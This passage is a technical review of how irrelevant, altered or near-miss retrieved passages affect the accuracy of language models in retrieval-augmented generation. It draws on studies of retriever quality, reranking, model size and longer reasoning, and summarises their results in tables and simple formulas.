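A strict instruction to answer only from the supplied context can prevent a model from using its own knowledge at all. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this instruction on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. With three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.6% from clean retrieved passages. The model had learned, for instance, that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it answered "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't include that fact.

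Fasolino then altered names, numbers or negations in the retrieved passages. With one of the three passages altered, the model lost 35.7% of the answers it had previously got right. It lost 54.0% with two altered and 72.0% with all three. The test used only 37 distinct questions, so these rates are rough, and the last could plausibly be between about 52% and 92%. Some of the lost answers were abstentions rather than false answers, and the model abstained more as more passages were altered. Still, knowing more does little to protect a model under this instruction, whatever its size.

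Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with GPT-4. It followed documents less often with a prompt that encouraged reasonable judgment than with one that required strict adherence. With the looser prompt, its confidence in its own answer also had more effect on whether it followed the documents.

### How firmly the model knows the answer

Knowing more could protect a model if it checks passages against its memory, and Wu and colleagues found that models do this to a limited extent. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its own answer before it saw any document. In all six subject areas, models with higher confidence were less likely to adopt the document's answer. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the highest rate, going from no confidence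 to complete confidence would lower that chance by 45 points, so confidence gives only partial protection.

Models also resisted figures that were far off. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but it accepted the reference answer of 30 mg when given the correct document. When Wu and colleagues changed the figure in the document to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg, but it accepted 45 mg. General knowledge of doses was enough to reject a figure ten times too high but not one that was 50% too high, and plausible distractors are by definition errors of the second kind.

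The data from Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, so they asked each model 200 of the questions with the options in three different orders. False passages had a lure rate of 71.1% on questions a model had answered correctly in the original order, and 55.3% on those it answered correctly in all three. The subject of the question made a bigger difference, with lure rates above 98% on minimum wages but only 37.3% on questions whose answers depend on location. Perhaps the models remembered the wage figures only weakly, though the questions also differed in wording and content.

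Models may have more useful information about their own certainty than they normally use. Wu and colleagues compared how probable GPT-4o's answer was with and without the document, adjusted for the higher apparent certainty of answers based on documents, and kept the answer that scored higher. Accuracy on their conflict questions rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, their measure of how often the model kept a wrong answer when the document was right also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

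If confidence explains only part of what a model accepts, the rest must come from the passage or from training. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested the effect of the passage in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected real web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and showed models one page for each side. They recorded how often the models' answers agreed with each page, then edited the pages and repeated the test. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or made models less likely to agree with a page. Adding a line at the top to identify the page's question made them substantially more likely to agree with it.

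For four of the five models Wan and colleagues tested, answers agreed much more often with pages whose embeddings were closer to the question. The similarity that gets a misleading passage retrieved therefore also helps it persuade the model. GPT-4 was a partial exception because it did not show this strong preference. That might be a sign that stronger models rely less on surface relevance, but GPT-4 is only one model from 2023, and all five models had been told to ignore what they knew and use only the text.

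They also asked models to rate how convincing each page was, but the ratings had little to do with which pages influenced their answers. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) later reported, similarly, that unreliable evidence influenced a model's answers but the model's confidence did not properly reflect that unreliability. Asking a model how much it trusts a passage is therefore a weak test of how much the passage will influence its answer.

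### Whether size makes it worse

The evidence so far concerns how well one model knows one fact. The exposure view is a stronger claim, that more capable models defer to documents even when they know the correct answer. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, and those results are the best support for this claim in their data.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
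|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known from memory, out of 959 | 388 | 454 | 512 |
| Lure rate, false passage only | 63.7% | 70.9% | 85.4% |
| Known questions on which the false passage failed | 141 | 132 | 75 |
| Lure rate, out-of-scope passage only | 18.3% | 17.4% | 24.6% |
| Lure rate, gold then false | 1.0% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Lure rate, false then gold | 28.4% | 51.5% | 51.8% |

The largest model knew the most and had the highest lure rate when given only a false passage. The rise may not be due to size, so other possible causes need checking.

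The comparison covers different questions for each model. The 32B model knew 124 more than the 8B model, and it may have known many of them only barely. But if it had kept everything the 8B model knew and been misled on every additional question, the false passage would still have failed on 141 questions, as it did with the 8B model. It failed on only 75, so the additional questions alone don't explain the difference. A shift towards more vulnerable subjects doesn't explain much either. Applying each subject's average lure rate across the six models to each model's mix of questions predicts a rise of about 2 points between the smallest and largest models, but the actual rise was almost 22.

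Compression is harder to rule out. Only the 32B model ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and Wang and colleagues did not run an uncompressed 32B model for comparison. Compression might explain some of the jump from 70.9% to 85.4%, but it cannot explain the increase in the last row of the table, almost all of which came between the 8B and 14B models, both uncompressed.

Some of the 8B model's apparent resistance may be indecision. The count of 141 includes questions on which the model declined to answer or chose some other wrong option, and it seems to hedge more than the 32B model. When the false passage came before the gold one, the 8B model chose neither the correct nor the planted answer on about 9% of questions, compared with less than half a percent for the 32B model.

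Wang and colleagues switched off thinking mode for all three models, so the results cover only a single forced choice of letter. A larger model might make better use of a chance to reason, and we can't tell from these results whether the ordering would stay the same with thinking mode on.

A model with a higher lure rate can still give more correct answers. When the gold passage came first, the 8B model correctly answered about 369 of the questions it knew and the 32B model about 495. When the false passage came first, they correctly answered about 241 and 245. The larger model's additional knowledge added roughly 125 correct answers in the first order and almost none in the second, so it still did better on average.

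Three models from one family are too few to support a general rule about size, and the other models tested don't follow one. Llama-3.1-8B had a lure rate of 77.8% with false passages alone, higher than Qwen3-14B and about the same as Gemma-3-12B. *M4-RAG* found the opposite of the Qwen3 trend on questions involving images. The Qwen3 results are good evidence that larger models don't automatically resist false passages better, but much weaker evidence that size itself makes models more susceptible.

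### Models that know equally much

Comparing models that know about the same amount separates knowledge from resistance more cleanly. Wu and colleagues happened to test two such models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. They answered 46.7% and 46.3% of the questions correctly from memory, and 94.1% and 93.9% with a correct document. When the model's remembered answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. This difference does not simply reflect a general tendency by Claude Opus to ignore documents, because when only the document was right, the two models followed it about equally often (90.3% for GPT-4o and 90.1% for Claude Opus).

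That is a twofold difference between two models that matched in prior knowledge and in their use of good documents. GPT-3.5, which had much less prior knowledge (34.4%), adopted wrong answers at nearly the same rate as GPT-4o. These results favour the view that robustness is a separate property, though Wu and colleagues could not identify what in the two models' training caused the difference. None of the experiments in this comparison used a frontier model from 2026.

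Knowledge still pays if distractors are rare enough. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, tested eight models on 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, each either true or false according to the fact-checkers at PolitiFact. The documents were real Reddit posts, which mislead through slant or omission more than through outright falsehood. Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew the most, and GPT-4o was the most accurate when the posts were all misleading:

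| Documents in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 67.3% | 7.2 points |
| Top search result | 70.1% | 64.8% | 5.3 points |
| Top five search results | 68.6% | 65.9% | 2.7 points |
| Misleading posts only | 36.0% | 46.0% | −10.0 points |

A search returned at least one misleading post for 21.3% of claims when the system took only the top result, and for 44.8% when it took five. Claude's lead shrank as more claims came with misleading posts, but it was still ahead with five results. The reversal in the last row may be partly due to the choice of claims, since only 788 of them had a misleading post. The way Zeng and colleagues chose the posts probably doesn't explain it, because they labelled a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, which should have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

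## Whether better retrieval brings more convincing distractors

A retriever fills a fixed number of places in the prompt, often five or ten, with the passages that score highest. If it is weak, many of those passages share only a few words or a broad topic with the question. A stronger retriever detects finer resemblance, so it finds the gold passage more often, but the wrong passages it returns are also closer to the question. In this invented example, two retrievers search the same collection for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015:

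| Rank | Weak retriever | Strong retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum age for a driving licence in California | California's minimum wage from 1 January 2016: $10.00 |
| 2 | California's state budget, January 2015 | California's minimum wage from 1 January 2015: $9.00 (gold) |
| 3 | How economists study minimum wages | San Francisco's minimum wage from 1 January 2015: $11.05 |
| 4 | Rest breaks under California labour law | A payroll blog that gives $10.00 as the 2015 rate |

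With the first list, the reader model has to rely on memory, but nothing suggests a particular wrong figure. The second list contains the answer along with three passages that suggest something else. The resemblance that makes those passages rank highly may also make them persuasive, as the tests by Wan and colleagues suggested.

Better retrieval can bring more convincing distractors only if the collection contains near misses and the retriever has improved at measuring how closely passages resemble the question. A retriever that had improved at judging whether a passage answers the question would rank the 2016 page lower.

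### Experiments with the gold passage always present

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested four small open models from 2023, all compressed to 4 bits, on 10,000 Natural Questions items. They gave the models the gold passage for each question, then added distractors, the highest-scoring passages that did not contain the answer. Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone. One distractor placed before it reduced accuracy to 42.8%, a loss of about a quarter and the largest for any of the four models. With 18 distractors and the gold passage in the middle, accuracy was 18.0%, about two thirds lower than with the gold passage alone.

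Part of that loss comes from adding any text at all. A single random passage in the same position lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 48.6%, more than half the drop that the distractor caused. The difference between random passages and distractors was clearer in longer prompts. With the gold passage next to the question and 18 others in front of it, accuracy was 55.9% if the others were random and 37.8% if they were distractors.

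The distractors in these tests came from Contriever, a general-purpose dense retriever. To see whether a better retriever would solve the problem, the researchers switched to ADORE, whose developers had trained it to reject hard negatives, or near misses. ADORE still retrieved distractors, and with one, two and four of them, Llama 2 scored about two points lower than with the same number from Contriever.

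*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison more systematic by combining one gold passage with varying numbers of wrong passages from four sources: the dense retrievers e5 and Contriever, BM25, and random sampling. On the test questions, e5 was the best retriever and BM25 the worst. The better the retriever, the more its wrong passages misled the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most capable of the three models tested, coped well with random passages but not with hard negatives. Many tests of long prompts use random filler, so they would miss this weakness.

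Jin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test without a guaranteed gold passage. The first 40 results included a relevant passage for 90% of questions with e5 and 73% with BM25. As they passed more of e5's results to four models, accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, it generally kept rising or dipped slightly. Accuracy that falls sharply from a high peak can still be above the weaker retriever's, so these results support passing on fewer passages more than they support using a worse retriever.

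They also tried putting the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the prompt, which models tended to attend to most. This helped when there were many passages but made almost no difference with few. A 2025 paper by Cuconasu and colleagues used prompts with at most ten passages and found that such arrangements did no better than random shuffling. The favoured positions increase the influence of distractors as much as that of gold passages.

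### How distracting a passage is

The count of questions with hard distractors relied on a score from Amiraz and colleagues, the probability that a model answers when it should abstain. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, they write this distracting effect as:

DE(q, p) = 1 − Pr(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

For the passage that wrongly linked "On the Road Again" to *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the effect was 0.97 or higher in all three of the 3-billion-parameter models that Amiraz and colleagues tested. It was 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Measuring the effect takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a full answer. But a model that ignores the instruction to abstain and answers correctly from memory counts as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the effect mainly to rank passages for the same question. They also use it to sort passages into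 hard distractors (above 0.8) and weak ones (below 0.2), and answers from memory could affect those labels.

They collected distractors in several ways. One was ordinary dense retrieval from Wikipedia, with and without a reranker, after which they discarded any passage that stated or implied the right answer. Another was a search skewed away from the answer. If E(q) is the embedding of the question and E(a) that of the correct answer, the search uses

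E(q) − λ·E(a)

as its query, where λ controls how strongly it avoids the answer. This favours passages close to the question but far from its answer. Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the passages that mention a wrong answer in a hypothetical, a denial or a hedge, as well as some on a related topic. Among these, the hedged ones were the most distracting on average and the related-topic ones the least. Ordinary retrieval with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions some other method found or wrote a worse one.

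Higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting for every retrieval method, and adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect in the top five positions. This supports the exposure view, in which irrelevant passages that are wrongly ranked highly also mislead the reader. But all these searches used the same embedding model, so they test the effect of adding a reranker and don't compare a range of weak and strong retrievers.

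The average also leaves out the relevant passages, which can make a reranker look worse than it is. Suppose the top five results contain four wrong passages with distracting effects of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.4. A reranker replaces the two least distracting with gold passages. The average over the remaining wrong passages rises to 0.7, although the reranker hasn't added any distractors.

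To measure the effect on answers, Amiraz and colleagues placed one distractor next to the gold passage and averaged over both orders. These are the results for the three Llama models:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 82.6% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Gold and weak distractor | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Gold and hard distractor | 71.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

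A hard distractor lowered the performance of all seven models tested by about 6 to 11 points. The largest model lost the least, but only slightly less than the 8B model. The same passages also tended to be the most distracting for different models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends largely on the passage. However, their evidence is a correlation between rankings. The rankings can be identical for two models even when one is far more susceptible, as the scores for the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage show.

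They then used their distractors for training. From 800 Natural Questions items they built three training sets with five passages per question. One used ordinary search results and another used reranked results. The third used the most distracting passages from all their methods, along with a gold passage in half the cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results on the remaining Natural Questions items were:

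| Training | Gold passage in prompt | No gold passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Reranked results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Most distracting passages | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Almost all the benefit of the harder training came when the prompt contained no gold passage. The model had presumably learned to fall back on its own knowledge when the passages didn't help. But when the prompt did contain the answer, it scored 3.4 points lower than it did after training on reranked results. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained more from the harder training. On WebQuestions, which it had not trained on, its overall accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 42.1% after training on the better of the other two sets.

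### When extra recall outweighs the distraction

An experiment that guarantees the gold passage measures only the cost of a better retriever. To include the benefit, let r be recall, here the share of questions for which the retriever finds a gold passage. Let G be the reader's accuracy when it gets one and N its accuracy when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then r·G + (1 − r)·N. If a better retriever raises recall to r′ but brings in worse distractors, which reduce the two accuracies to G′ and N′, the change is:

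gain = (r′ − r)·(G − N) − r′·(G − G′) − (1 − r′)·(N − N′)

The first term is the benefit of finding more gold passages. The other two are the harm from more convincing distractors, one for when a gold passage is also retrieved and one for when it isn't.

If a reader is right 80% of the time with a gold passage and 20% without, raising recall from 73% to 90%, the two figures from Jin and colleagues, adds 17% × 60 = 10.2 points of accuracy. In the experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, swapping a weak distractor for a hard one lowered accuracy by between 5 and 8 points. Even if the better retriever made that swap on every question, and the swap did as much harm without a gold passage as with one, accuracy would still be 2 to 5 points higher than with the weaker retriever.

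A small upgrade to a retriever that is already good is riskier. Raising recall from 95% to 97% adds only 1.2 points on the same assumptions. If giving the reader a hard distractor in place of a weak one lowers the score by six points on a question, the upgrade does net harm once this happens on more than a fifth of questions.

Distractors also reduce accuracy more when they contradict the gold passage. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a retrieved set that contained the answer. On its medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the altered document conflicted with the right answer. The percentages would fit a sample of only 57 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But under the assumptions above, recall would have to rise by 20 points to offset a 12-point drop in accuracy on every question.

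For weak readers, retrieval itself can do net harm. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) split its questions into those a model could answer from memory and those it could not. A 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the answers. With ordinary, noisy retrieval it lost 51.2 points on those questions and gained 8.0 on the rest, for a net change of:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

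With perfect retrieval, the net change was +4.2 points. Better retrieval therefore improved the result by about 7 points, even for a model that used it badly. Most of the loss on known questions remained, at 41.6 points, so the model's difficulty came as much from reading passages at all as from their quality.

Developers usually tune retrievers with scores that ignore these costs. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, surrounded a relevant passage with either four weak or four hard distractors. Llama-3.3-70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly in the first case and 83.5% in the second, but standard retrieval scores would rate the two lists as equal. They propose a score that counts distraction as well:

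UDCG = σ( (sum of u⁺ + γ · sum of u⁻) / k )

Here k is the number of passages, and the function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a relevant passage, u⁺ is the probability that the model answers from that passage alone. For an irrelevant one, u⁻ is the negative of its distracting effect. A weight of γ = 1/3 worked well across several models and sets of questions. At that weight, a fully persuasive distractor offsets a third of the value of a fully useful gold passage. In a list of fixed length, replacing a harmless passage with a new candidate would then be worthwhile if the candidate's chance of being relevant were more than a third of its chance of being a hard distractor. This is only a rule of thumb, because Trappolini and colleagues chose the weight by how well the score tracked accuracy in open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

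### Swapping retrievers over a fixed collection

The most direct test of the net effect changes only the retriever. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* for this purpose from BrowseComp, a set of questions that OpenAI designed to be hard to answer by browsing the web. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 web documents. Each question has on average 76 hard negatives and about six documents that human annotators verified as evidence. To find the negatives, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into simpler ones and searched for those on Google.

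Search agents then answered the questions using either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever. Recall in this table is the share of evidence documents that an agent retrieved over its whole search. The last column is accuracy divided by recall.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 → dense | Recall, BM25 → dense | Accuracy / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 61.7% → 79.0% | 0.91 → 0.89 |
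| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 56.6% → 73.2% | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% → 42.9% | 35.5% → 52.6% | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 23.0% → 50.8% | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 22.8% → 35.3% | 0.83 → 0.81 |

Every agent became more accurate with the better retriever, including the five not in the table. The ratio in the last column barely changed. If the stronger retriever's near misses had done serious extra harm, the ratio should have fallen, because accuracy would have risen much less than recall. The ratio is a crude check, since an agent may need only some of the evidence, but it shows no sign of a large hidden harm. Accuracy also rose across three sizes of the same dense retriever. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, it went from 3.5% with BM25 to 4.1%, 7.8% and 10.4% as the retriever grew.

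These results come from the conditions most favourable to better retrieval. With the full question as the query, BM25's first five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence documents, compared with 14.5% for the dense retriever, so recall had a lot of room to improve. BM25 may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) examined why it performs so poorly on this collection's long documents and tested different values for its constants. The hard negatives were not written to assert false answers, so the test provides little evidence about false in-scope passages.

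The size of the collection also mattered. When Chen and colleagues added general web pages to bring it to 9.8 million documents, the dense retriever's advantage with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. This was partly because the new pages crowded out the evidence and partly because BM25 improved, probably thanks to better statistics on how rare each word is. An upgrade that helps on a small, curated collection may therefore help much less on the open web.

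All the agents date from 2025. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *CORE* (2026) also includes a version that transfers the questions to an independently built web collection. But nobody seems to have published the same retriever swap with a 2026 frontier model.

### Long documents and newer readers

Some evidence suggests that near-miss distractors do less harm to more capable models. In *UTILMEM* (2026), models answered questions from records of past conversations with a user. The prompt contained all the necessary records, along with ten others that were either similar to them or unrelated. Qwen3-30B scored 18.6 points lower with the similar records than with the unrelated ones. The difference was 10.4 points for Qwen3-235B and 8.2 for Qwen3-Max. The tests by Wang and colleagues showed the opposite trend, with the largest Qwen3 model the most easily misled by false passages. The distractors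 in *UTILMEM* were presumably true records of something else, which a more capable model can rule out by reading carefully.

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested whole documents instead of short passages. For each of 270 questions about long PDFs such as financial reports and manuals, they put the right document in a prompt with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic (hard negatives) or random. The random ones were hard negatives from other questions, so the two groups had similar lengths and origins. The models included two from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.

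| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With two similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| With four similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Only GPT-5 mini clearly did worse with similar documents than with random ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. Those gaps are 8 and 11 questions out of 270 from a single run, although pooling the two made the difference statistically significant. The similar documents also made the prompts slightly longer, which could explain some of the difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy in any condition.

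With losses this small, even a modest gain in recall would justify a better retriever. But the distractors were easier than those in the earlier experiments. Luo and colleagues chose documents by topic and removed any that might contain the right answer, whereas Amiraz and colleagues selected hard distractors because models tried to answer from them. The small losses may therefore be due as much to easier distractors as to better models.

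### Ranking by something other than resemblance

If ranking by similarity causes the problem, a system could rank by something else or not rank at all. Tian and colleagues improved retrieval from near-identical tables by reranking them according to whether they could answer the question. In the later *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents directly with command-line tools, without an index.

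Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, rank documents by how well they protect the reader from error. Their concern is the user who asks a question with a mistake built into it, such as how shark cartilage stops tumours. A retriever that looks for resemblance may return pages that share the mistake. Their method, CoRM-RAG, works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each training question in five ways, adding either a false belief or an unrelated sentence. One example is "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" The correct answer stays the same.
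2. A second model tries to answer every version using one candidate document at a time.
3. The document's score is the share of versions that the model answers correctly with it.
4. A small reranker learns to predict this score, so the system doesn't need to repeat the process when a user asks a question.

They tested it on Natural Questions in original and altered form, with Qwen3-8B as the reader:

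| Ranking method | Original questions | Altered questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32.4% | 28.0% | 4.4 |
| Contriever | 45.8% | 39.5% | 6.3 |
| Contriever with a standard reranker | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| The same, trained on altered questions | 54.3% | 48.0% | 6.3 |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 1.3 |

Contriever, the better retriever, lost more points than BM25 but was still 11.5 points more accurate on the altered questions. Adding a standard reranker also raised accuracy slightly on both sets. Neither result supports the idea that better ranking by similarity leaves users worse off overall.

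CoRM-RAG beat the standard reranker by 11.7 points on altered questions. Training an ordinary reranker on the same kind of altered questions gained 7.1 of those points, so the new way of scoring documents accounts for the other 4.6. The new scoring improved robustness with almost no change in accuracy on the original questions, where CoRM-RAG was marginally behind the retrained reranker. CoRM-RAG's reranker also helped GPT-4o, which was not used in its training. GPT-4o's accuracy on altered questions was 53.2% with this reranker and 46.9% with the standard one.

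The system can also use the document scores to decide when to abstain. When it declined to answer the 20% of altered questions with the lowest scores, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 52.6% to 62.0%. As a share of all altered questions, correct answers fell only from 52.6% to 49.6%, while wrong answers fell from 47.4% to 30.4%.

Liu and colleagues used the same methods to create their test and training questions, although a different model wrote the test questions. Training on some kinds of mistake did not protect well against another. Accuracy on questions with a false belief about a person or thing fell from 50.2% to 45.4% when they left such questions out of the training data. All the mistakes were in the questions, so the results don't show how the reranker would treat a well-written page that gives $10.00 as the 2015 wage when the user asks a neutral question.

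## Whether longer reasoning corrects or deepens the error

A reranker can judge whether a passage can answer the question before the reader model sees any passages. A reader with test-time reasoning can make the same judgement itself, for example by noting which year each page on California's minimum wage covers. A model that answers immediately has to resolve any conflict between pages while it produces the first words of its answer.

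Written reasoning can also make an error worse. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the reasoning begins with "California's rate rose to $10.00 in January", later steps may treat that as settled. The model might then do the arithmetic for a week's pay correctly but get the wrong total because it used the wrong rate.

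A small calculation shows when each effect wins. Suppose that at every step, a model on the right track has a probability a of adopting a false premise, and a model on the wrong track has a probability b of noticing and recovering. If p is the share of questions on which the model is on the right track, then after one more step:

new p = p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·b

Suppose each reasoning step has a probability a of turning a correct answer wrong and a probability b of correcting a wrong one. Over many steps, accuracy p approaches b / (a + b), whatever its starting value. With invented values of 2% for a and 8% for b, that limit is 80%. After ten steps, a model that starts at 60% reaches 73%, but one that starts at 98% falls to 86%. With the same a and b, longer reasoning therefore helps on hard questions, where accuracy starts below the limit, and hurts on easy ones, where it starts above. Distractors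 presumably raise a and may lower b, which would reduce the accuracy that long reasoning approaches.

### Easy puzzles with misleading details

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023), collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which the same model does worse when it reasons for longer. The contest's tasks showed little of this effect. Standard arithmetic tests didn't show it either, even the problems containing an irrelevant sentence (Shi and colleagues, 2023). Reasoning models of 2025 stayed highly accurate on those however long they reasoned.

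Gema and colleagues therefore wrote new puzzles. A typical one begins "You have a cat and a dog", continues with one to five distracting details, and ends by asking how many animals you have. The answer is always two. In one version the details are numerical, such as a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams, and in the other they are snippets of Python code. Each version has 2,500 questions.

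Reasoning length was varied in two ways. In the controlled setup, prompts requested more or less reasoning, with instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token limit. OpenAI's models were run at their built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In the natural setup, the model decided how long to reason. Five answers to each question were collected and sorted from shortest to longest, and accuracy was compared across the five resulting groups. Sorting within each question prevents hard questions from filling the group of long answers.

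These are the results for the puzzles with numerical distractors as reasoning got longer:

| Model | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | From nearly 100% to about 85–90% | A similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | From 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | Roughly steady | A slight fall |

With Python snippets as the distractors in the controlled setup, longer reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% and barely changed R1's. OpenAI o3 started lower but became more accurate as it reasoned longer. o3 may be steadier partly because it tends to reason more briefly on these puzzles than the other two models.

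Gema and colleagues repeatedly saw models start with the distracting details, consider the simple answer, then return to the details and get the question wrong. The models seemed to be trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. That habit suits exam problems, where most of the figures matter, but not search results.

Distractors didn't always hurt performance. When the puzzles imitated the wording of a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors in the controlled setup. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 mistook the familiar wording for a hard problem, and that the distractors made the resemblance less obvious. In a separate grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models away from a reasonable first guess and towards plausible but irrelevant factors. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

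The puzzles differ greatly from retrieval tasks. They are short, none of the distractors states a wrong answer, and the model has no documents to compare. All the models were also almost perfect on the numerical version with little or no reasoning, so further reasoning could barely raise their accuracy but could lower it a lot, as with the model that starts at 98% in the calculation above.

### Tests with longer documents

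Lee and colleagues ran a broader test in January 2026 with 2,766 questions from 11 existing test sets, covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They tested each question without distractors, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with hard negatives. The distractors were usually more than 12,000 tokens long. All seven models were reasoning models from 2025.

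They also sorted five answers per question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on a test of social bias and a test of logic, but more accurate on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. With hard negatives as distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model and test set in the comparison, including MuSiQue.

Three of the 11 sets are retrieval tasks. MultihopRAG resembles MuSiQue, while Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. The earlier comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, based on averages over all 11 sets, put them level at an exposure rate of about 73%. The retrieval tasks give very different figures. On MuSiQue, the tie point is:

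e* = (87.3 − 85.0) / [(87.3 − 85.0) + (64.3 − 37.4)] = 2.3 / 29.2 ≈ 8%

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Pro, clean → hard negatives | gpt-oss-120b, clean → hard negatives | Exposure rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.3% → 37.4% | 85.0% → 64.3% | 8% |
| MultihopRAG | 84.0% → 33.0% | 77.0% → 72.4% | 15% |
| SealQA | 65.6% → 64.0% | 60.4% → 37.6% | None (Gemini is always ahead) |

On MuSiQue, gpt-oss-120b is slightly weaker than Gemini on clean questions but becomes more reliable once about one question in twelve comes with an effective distractor. If 20% of questions had one, gpt-oss-120b would score 80.9% and Gemini 77.3%. On SealQA, Gemini is better whatever the share of questions with distractors, so neither model is more robust in general, even within retrieval.

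These are pass@k scores, which estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Lee and colleagues set k to 8 unless the original test set specified another number. But a user normally sees one answer, and the tie point for single answers could be higher or lower. If k was 8 on MuSiQue, Gemini's 37.4% means that it typically failed all eight attempts on more than 60% of the questions with hard negatives, so asking again would not have helped much.

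The source of the hard negatives is unclear too. The main text describes them as synthetic, written by a language model, but the appendix says the retrieval tasks use hard negatives from the original test sets. The social bias results are also reported inconsistently. Lee and colleagues blame random documents for a fall from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek R1, but their table lists both falls under hard negatives. With random documents, the scores were 90.0% and 87.0%, which is much weaker support for their claim that unrelated text can undermine a model's alignment.

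Much of the largest reported overall drop, 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, comes from the use of the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. This model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average over the 11 sets, the overall drop is about 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still falls behind gpt-oss-120b under hard negatives when ordinary averages are used, with 57.0% against 59.8%.

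To find out how distractors affect certainty, Lee and colleagues added up to ten hard negatives per question and measured entropy. For a token with possible values i, entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

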